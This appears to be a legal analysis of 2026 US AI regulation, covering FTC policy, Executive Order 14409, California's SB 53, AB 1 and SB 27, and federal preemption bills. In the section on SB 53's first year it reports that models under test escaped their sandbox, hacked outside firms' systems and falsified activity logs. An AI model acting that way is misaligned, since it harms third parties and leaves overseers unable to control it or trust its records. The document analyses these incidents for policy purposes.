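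Both sides overstate their case. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the NCLC, which represents low-income consumers, accuses the commission of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The second case shows that such a claim would be wrong. The attorneys general wrote that adjusting models to comply with discrimination law does not reduce their accuracy at all, but the first case shows that some adjustments would.

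A law that required equal selection rates regardless of qualifications would force errors in the first case, but none of the state laws on hiring software discussed earlier clearly requires that. Under ordinary disparate-impact law, the employer in the first case could defend its perfect tool as job-related, while the employer in the second could not easily defend a proxy that rejects qualified people. Even a rule requiring equal error rates would allow the perfect tool, because the tool makes no errors in either group.

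These cases depend on someone eventually being able to check who was qualified. Many requests to a general-purpose chatbot can't be checked that way. As Sayyed noted, a question about a marriage or a request for a persuasive essay has no single accurate response. The law firm ZwillGen made a related objection in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the commission misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers choose the training data and then adjust the model's behavior, so there is no neutral, unaltered model to compare the result with.

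### Why a policy statement cannot preempt state law

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it intends to use its existing powers. Such statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). If the commission adopted this statement and then sued the vendor, it would still have to prove every element of deception, and the vendor could argue that the policy was wrong. Colorado's law would remain in force until a court ruled against it or legislators changed it.

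To create a binding rule on deception, the FTC must follow a slower procedure set by Congress, with advance notice, informal hearings and review by the courts. The commission has used rules to override state policy before. In 1985, a federal appeals court upheld its ban on certain debt collection methods that state law had allowed. Months before the draft appeared, Jung (2026) argued in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the agency would need a long rulemaking to preempt state AI laws.

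Courts might still give a final statement some weight if they found its reasoning careful. The think tank TechFreedom pointed out that inviting public comments can help an agency earn that weight, as it helped the FTC in a 2010 case. But since 2024, the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court also gave little weight to a federal agency's view that its drug-labeling rules preempted state claims.

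The draft may influence companies anyway. A vendor that discovers a faulty proxy might hesitate to fix it, fearing that the FTC would call the correction ideological. EFF warned that the vague standard could let officials put informal pressure on developers. EPIC (2026) argued that a company complying with state AI laws deceives nobody, and that a company ignoring them is more likely to deceive consumers. Arnold & Porter advised that developers should be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons.

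Comments closed on July 31, and as of early December 2026 the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. No court has ruled on the theory, but one might consider it if the commission sued a developer, or if a company sued by a state argued that Section 5 prevented it from complying with the state's law. That company would have to explain why it could not have told its customers what it had changed.

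## June to December 2026: federal control of frontier models and California's plans for stricter rules

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent a year opposing state rules on AI, began to influence when companies could release their best models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. A developer could obey California's SB 53 while doing what federal officials wanted. But that summer several companies' models broke into outside systems, and SB 53 did not clearly require anyone to report the break-ins. California officials and legislators now want the power to stop a dangerous model or slow its development. Such a power could conflict with federal policy much more directly than SB 53 does.

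### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

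The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may get the model later than those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

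The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration had no choice, because the order cites no statute that would support a licensing system and courts would quickly block a system without one.

### The models that the government held back

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. A company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public service, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. Both became available again on July 1.

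OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

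The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the 60-day deadline for the framework passed on August 1 without a published document. On August 3, a group of senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that the federal government in effect licenses frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders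 still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

People with different politics concluded that the government was in effect licensing frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) saw GPT-5.6 as the sign that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

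"Licensing" fairly describes how the labs behaved, because two leading developers kept models from the public until federal officials were satisfied. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of court review. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the foreign-policy think tank CFR, blames Congress's inaction for what it calls "ad hoc legal contortions".

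But for the states, the legal form matters more than the practical effect. A license created by Congress can give its holder a right that states must respect. Informal clearance means only that the federal government does not object. Export controls rest on a statute, so they bind developers and could override a conflicting state law, but lifting them only ends a federal prohibition and does not oblige any state to allow the model.

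### Whether a developer can obey both

SB 53 does not require companies to release models, so Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable without violating it. Giving the government early access is also compatible with SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it "deploys" a model, but the law's definition of that term excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

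The trusted partners are a harder case. If they use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks, the developer has probably deployed it, because third parties are using it. Suppose the California lab gives federal testers access on March 1, 2027, releases the model to 20 partners on March 31 and opens it to the public on April 20. Its transparency report would be due by March 31, almost three weeks before the public launch. Federal officials might prefer to keep the partner stage quiet, but that would not excuse the lab from publishing.

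The lab could still leave sensitive material out of the report, because SB 53 permits redactions that are necessary for national security or to comply with federal law. If a classified test found that the model could disable a power grid, the lab could withhold the finding. It would have to describe and justify the redaction only as far as the security concern allowed. It might not have to mention the test at all, because the required summaries cover assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, and the government would have conducted this one.

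The developer therefore avoids a conflict, but Californians may get a report without its most important result. The developer also makes the first decision about what is too sensitive to publish. The attorney general could challenge a redaction in court, but this would be hard if he could not see the classified evidence behind it.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. If agreements under the secret framework count as contracts, an agency and a lab could release the lab from a state duty by agreeing to a confidentiality term. This would not require a court to find that federal law preempts SB 53, because the exception is in SB 53 itself.

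The executive order could not replace California's own incident reports under the equivalence clause, because it contains no incident-reporting standard. The framework might contain one, but California would first have to designate it by regulation, which it can hardly do with a document it cannot publish. In August, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* was still asking what makes a model "covered". A framework limited to hacking ability would also leave out some of the dangers that SB 53 addresses, such as help with biological weapons.

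### SB 53's first year

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential website where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public cannot tell how many reports have arrived, because the office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

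Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of OpenAI over a separate hacking incident, but he does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 against any developer by early December.

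That incident became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

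Most of the statute's definition supports him. The break-in injured nobody, and SB 53 counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it leads to "death or bodily injury". The damage was also below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

A model's deception of its own developer can count without any injury, but only if it takes place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the evaluation clause as excluding OpenAI's test.

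The clause may be narrower than that. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive OpenAI. Outside investigators found that the models had falsified parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the deception was reportable, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first and may never have to explain a decision not to report.

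The gap was partly deliberate. Late amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53's whistleblower provisions kept one broader definition, under which a theft of weights counts even if it damages only property.

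A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was never meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit makes sense for ordinary break-ins by human hackers, but less sense when a developer's own models hack outsiders without being told to, because such hacking is early evidence of the loss of control the law was written to address. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

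*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best case for SB 53 as a first step. It describes an "evidence dilemma": if governments act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, people may be harmed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The report concludes that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and must increase the supply of competent evaluators. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.

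By that standard, SB 53's first year was disappointing. The most useful evidence came from companies that chose to disclose it, and OpenAI's outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect a lab or demand its records, although Carnegie's report describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. LawAI concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by investigations. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

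### The November recommendations and two new laws

Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that convened four outside experts to recommend changes. California's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its report on November 18. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that:

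- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment;
- companies report more incidents and prove that they can shut their models down;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

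The first proposal would reverse the basic design of SB 53, which currently lets a lab comply by writing a modest safety plan and following it. Under a state standard, the plan itself could be unlawful.

Newsom also told agencies to implement two recently signed laws faster. According to the governor's office, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws could help provide the evaluators that mandatory testing would need, and perhaps some of the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

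### AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced bills based on the recommendations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. The table draws on her *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) and on *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
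|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incidents | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Also loss of control of the kind seen in summer 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
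| Independent oversight | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Orders to contain an incident or disclose information |

The lower computing threshold would cover many more models. The cluster in the earlier example, which needs about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, would reach 10^25 in less than 12 days. The spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up that trains powerful models but sells nothing yet.

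SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes further. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of a lab's computing power that can go to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models to build better ones. It could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills and writes that SB 27 is meant to seriously slow progress and could do so.

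Bonta is backing both bills, and he presented SB 27 with Becker, as White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom will not be in office to sign them, since a new governor takes over in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also supports new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

### Why a power to stop a model could cause a real conflict

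State and federal demands conflict when one government orders a lab to stop running a model and the other needs the model to keep running. A lab can publish a safety plan and still do almost anything federal officials ask. It can also obey two bans at once, so Anthropic could have complied if California had prohibited Mythos during the same 19 days.

Suppose the California lab's model begins attacking outside systems, and the state orders the lab to shut it down. The Defense Department is using the same model to protect military networks under a contract that requires uninterrupted service. The lab cannot both obey the order and fulfill the contract.

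The federal government would have a strong case. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court barred Arkansas from requiring a contractor on an Air Force base to hold a state license, because federal officials had already judged the contractor fit for the work. California could avoid this dispute by exempting federal uses from its shutdown orders. SB 53 already makes an exception for federal contracts, and legislators could add the same one to the new powers.

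Commercial uses are different. If the National Security Agency had cleared the model, the lab might argue that California could not overrule the decision. It could cite *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a man from doing patent work that his federal registration allowed. But that registration rested on an act of Congress, while clearance under Executive Order 14409 comes from a voluntary process, and the order disclaims any power to issue permits.

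The administration could also argue that a state cap frustrates the national policy of AI dominance, but a close precedent favors California. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the state's moratorium on new nuclear power plants, although Congress had long promoted nuclear energy. The Court reasoned that the federal goal of developing nuclear energy did not override all other concerns.

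The Court upheld the moratorium in that case because the state had economic reasons for it, but said that federal law left states no room to regulate nuclear safety. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI, so California can now openly give safety as its reason for regulating. It could no longer do so if Congress reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government.

SB 27 would be harder to defend than an emergency order because of its effects in other states. The Texas vendor can go on using a lab's model when the lab publishes a document for California, but if California capped the lab's research, customers in every state would get weaker models or wait longer for them. The state could answer that it regulates work done within its borders, where several leading developers are based. That answer fails for a model trained by staff and in a data center in Texas. California would then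 have to rely on its power over products sold in the state, and a limit on research is only loosely connected to a sale.

Free speech could be a further obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. An order not to publish weights would be the easiest to challenge on free speech grounds. Limits on computing power look more like regulation of conduct, and an order to switch off a model that is breaking into other companies' systems looks even more like it.

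The best federal argument is that one government should decide whether to hold back a frontier model, because stopping one can affect military readiness and competition with China, and 50 states could make 50 different decisions. The administration can no longer say that holding back a dangerous model is contrary to American policy, since it has done so itself. The argument for a single decision-maker is a good reason for Congress to create a federal power to stop models, with published rules and court review, but it does not give the executive branch a veto over California in the meantime. A draft federal bill would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

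## June to December 2026: bills in Congress on which state laws survive

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would suspend state laws on AI development. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan released a revision that would leave stricter state laws in force. Congress has passed none of them. Their wording matters because a federal statute, unlike an executive order, could immediately override most of SB 53.

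### The June draft

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a 269-page draft focused mainly on model safety and effects on workers. The draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as SB 53 does, and outside auditors would have checked how well developers managed risk. In exchange, it would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

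"Development" meant what a developer does before deploying a model, such as setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities". A duty to publish a safety framework clearly regulates development, but it is less clear that a duty to report an incident involving a model already on the market does, because the incident happens after deployment.

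Some commentators thought the draft would preempt only the three frontier-model laws. Trahan's office expected it to also preempt AB 2013, California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Bullock also expects courts to read it broadly, considering what a state law does as well as what it mentions. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which California could not do. By the same reasoning, a state rule addressed to deployers would still be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining a model. Some state laws on children's use of chatbots might be preempted for this reason.

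Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, some of California's regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's SB 26-189. His prediction for Colorado looks too broad. The Texas vendor's duty to describe its training data arguably concerns development, but the Denver employer's duty to tell applicants about the tool and offer human review is unrelated to the tool's training.

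### The FRONTIER Act's three areas

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states and cities to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- audits and other outside checks on that work;
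- reports to governments about safety incidents.

The word "new" could mean later than the federal act, which would spare SB 53, or additional to the federal duties, which would not spare it. The word "enforce" supports the second reading, since a state enforces laws it already has. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, also supports the second reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But Congress does not vote on a summary, and California could still argue for the first reading.

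The bill does not define "substantive obligations" either. A duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor is surely substantive, but a rule about the form of a document, such as Illinois's requirement that summaries be machine-readable, might count as procedural and survive.

The federal duties would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 protects every "developer", defined as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless it only deploys the model. States therefore could not require catastrophic-risk disclosures from smaller developers, even though federal law would require nothing from them. California's AB 1 would lose its disclosure rules for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise the federal threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

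Section 9 also has no end date, so the July bill's preemption, though narrower than the June draft's, was permanent. It would have taken effect on enactment. If Congress had enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer have enforced SB 53's framework duty from that day, while large developers would have had until March 1, 2028, to publish a federal framework. Labs might have kept their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year neither SB 53 nor the new federal act would have required labs to follow them.

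The clause would cover AB 1's state-assigned evaluators, which count as outside checks, and any state "approval" required before release. It does not clearly cover AB 1's containment orders or SB 27's limits on computing power, because the three areas do not include orders to stop a model or caps on research. Those two measures are the California proposals most likely to cause a real conflict.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A lab could argue that the bill, once enacted, preempts state laws by implication, because a state order could interfere with the secretary's decision to leave a model running. The bill also makes this power the only way to restrict a model because of such a risk, which might have ruled out the improvised export controls of June. However,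 the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, including the president, and California could cite that limit as evidence that Congress had left the states' powers intact.

### What the savings clauses would keep

The July bill's savings clauses would let states keep four kinds of law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how people use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules for state governments' own AI. The clause on use and deployment, which mentions civil rights and privacy laws, applies only if the state does not impose substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release".

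Colorado's notices to job applicants would clearly meet the condition. The vendor's duty to document its tool might not, but that duty does not concern catastrophic risk, so section 9(b) would not displace it anyway.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and SB 315 would probably survive too, because they govern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses. Their survival matters because the sponsors' summary of the July bill mentions no whistleblower protections. The June draft had some, but Bullock criticized them for covering only employees who reported violations of federal law, not those who warned of a serious but legal danger.

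State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. However, under the bill's rules on independent verification, a state could not sue a developer while the US attorney general was already suing it over the same violation.

### From ceiling to floor

In July, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers a "single, clear national standard" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). On November 19 she released a summary of a revised version that replaces section 9(b) with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The last column below is therefore based on floor preemption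 and the assumption that the federal duties stay roughly as they were in July.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaced for three years; reports on released models disputed | Displaced, probably except whistleblower protections | Kept where more protective; disputed where stricter on one point and looser on another |
| New York RAISE Act | Displaced for three years; reports on released models disputed | Displaced, probably including the disclosure statement | Kept where more protective; disputed where stricter on one point and looser on another |
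| Illinois SB 315's audit duty | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Disputed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disputed, especially the employer's duties | Kept | Kept |

### Who decides which law is more protective

Illinois's audit requirement shows why a federal floor can be hard to apply. The July bill would require a similar annual compliance audit of every large developer. It would also require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Illinois's auditors check only compliance, so the federal rule would be stricter for very large developers.

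But the two governments define a large developer differently. Illinois counts frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill counts those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Take two companies that have each trained a frontier model:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $600 million | $80 million |
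| Revenue over three years | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| AI spending over three years | $800 million | $2 billion |
| Audit under Illinois law | Yes | No |
| Audit under the July bill | No | Yes |

Illinois law is more protective for Company A, and federal law is more protective for Company B. Judging which law is more protective overall requires deciding which company matters more.

Incident reporting raises the same problem. The July bill covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in by OpenAI's models that SB 53 missed. New York's definition is narrower, but its deadline is 72 hours. If the final federal deadline were ten days, New York's law would require faster reports but cover fewer incidents. The June draft's definition was broader than the state laws' in one respect and narrower in another. The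 Future of Privacy Forum found that it did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers.

A court could compare the laws as a whole, but a judge would then have to weigh one law's shorter deadline against the other's broader definition with no common scale. If the court instead compared them point by point, the lab would report injuries to New York within 72 hours and other losses of control to the Commerce Department within ten days. That is workable, but it combines the strictest parts of both laws into a set of rules that neither legislature voted for.

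Federal health-privacy law preserves state privacy rules that are "more stringent", and federal regulations define that term by subject. On patients' access to their own records, for example, a state rule is more stringent if it gives them greater access. An AI bill could likewise specify that a shorter deadline or a broader definition of an incident is more protective.

If the bill doesn't settle the question, courts will decide, probably after companies sue. Congress could give the decision to the Commerce Department instead, but that would let an administration that considers many state AI laws "onerous" rank them. It would be simpler to let states add requirements, as the federal law on hazardous substances does, and make companies follow both sets of rules, because nobody would have to rank the laws. But weaker state rules would also remain, and companies would have to keep filing reports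 that gave regulators no new information.

### The rival proposals

The SAFE AI Act would also set a federal floor that states could exceed. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline on the same day as Trahan's revision. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

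Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the SAFE AI Act or Trahan's revision, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

Two other proposals would displace more state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described a draft under negotiation that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Until Anthropic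 publishes the new wording, it is unclear whether the bill would displace only laws like SB 53 or other state laws too.

Congress can decide how much power to give the federal government separately from whether to preempt state laws. The Senate draft and the MONITOR Act would both let the federal government block a model, but one would override state laws and the other would leave stronger state laws in force.

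### The case for a ceiling

In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". They argued that protection should not depend on where someone lives, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the value of displacing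 three laws that bind only frontier developers.

Bullock gives a better reason for federal rules, although he opposed the June draft's preemption. He argues that the Commerce Department can write and update technical regulations that no state agency could match. SB 53, for example, lets xAI comply with a framework that describes its safety practices in little detail. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. The federal proposals would address both problems by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and licensing auditors.

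That argument supports a federal law but does not require it to bar stricter state rules. A federal regulator could set higher standards while California kept its own. Bullock objected mainly that the June draft would block state laws from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and Congress may again fail to act. He would accept "one-to-one preemption", which displaces state rules on frameworks, audits and incidents only where federal rules replace them.

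The July bill came close to that exchange. It spared Colorado's law and confined preemption to the three subjects that the federal rules covered. It fell short in its treatment of smaller developers and in allowing a year without an enforceable framework. It would also have let the Commerce Department update the minimum requirements for frameworks, so the administration in office could have chosen to improve the federal standard without a new act of Congress.

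### The case for a floor, or for no preemption

Supporters of a federal floor want every American to have some protection while letting states respond first to new dangers. Jacobs cited the models that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. SB 53 had missed those incidents, and California proposed stricter rules within months. A federal ceiling could prevent that kind of correction.

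The industry could object that a federal floor would leave the existing patchwork of state laws in place. The clauses that let developers meet state duties through an equivalent federal standard partly address this. The FRONTIER Act includes both incident reporting and independent audits, so Illinois might accept it in place of its own rules if the federal deadline were short enough. Developers would then follow one set of rules. But a state could stop accepting the federal standard whenever it wanted stricter rules, so companies would have less certainty than under a federal ceiling.

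Others want no preemption, for the federalist reasons that many opponents of the 2025 moratorium gave. But states would lose little under a federal floor, which would displace only rules weaker than the federal ones. The stronger objection to their position is that no state can build the expertise or handle the classified information needed to supervise frontier models.

A bill that does not mention preemption would not guarantee that state laws survive, because courts could still find that a state rule conflicted with the new federal scheme. States that want to keep their laws are therefore safer if the bill expressly makes its requirements a floor, although the savings clause in *Geier* did not prevent implied preemption.

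### What the midterms changed

Democrats won a House majority in November's midterm elections. From January they will control the committees and the schedule, so a bill that overrides state laws will need their support to reach a vote.

Many of them disliked the earlier versions. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Democrat Ted Lieu of California, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Trahan announced her change to a floor 16 days after the election. The timing suggests that the result influenced her, but she had already drawn criticism over preemption before June, and the summer's hacking incidents had strengthened the case for state laws.

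The elections did not give supporters of a federal floor the power to enact one alone. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Enacting a federal floor now requires one too.

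None of the proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two committees on July 23 and lists no later action.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Suspends laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
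| FRONTIER Act, July text | Ceiling in three areas | Introduced as H.R. 9925; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Floor | Summary published, full text unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | Floor | Outline released November 19; not introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| Senate draft reported in September | Overrides state AI laws | Apparently not introduced |
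| Anthropic's bill | Overrides some state laws | Leaked draft; company rewriting the preemption wording |

Bills expire if they have not become law when a Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

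## 2025 to 2026: how companies complied and what they lobbied for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each published a safety framework meant for more than one jurisdiction, and none of the six is specific to New York or Illinois. Compliance was harder for companies that sell or use hiring software, because applicants have different rights in different states and Colorado changed its rules while companies were preparing for them. Several developers have lobbied for a single national rule, although their own frameworks suggest that differences between the frontier-model laws are a small burden for them.

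### One framework for several laws

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic would therefore risk a penalty under SB 53 for departing from the framework, but probably not for departing from the policy.

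OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework for the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described its separate Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

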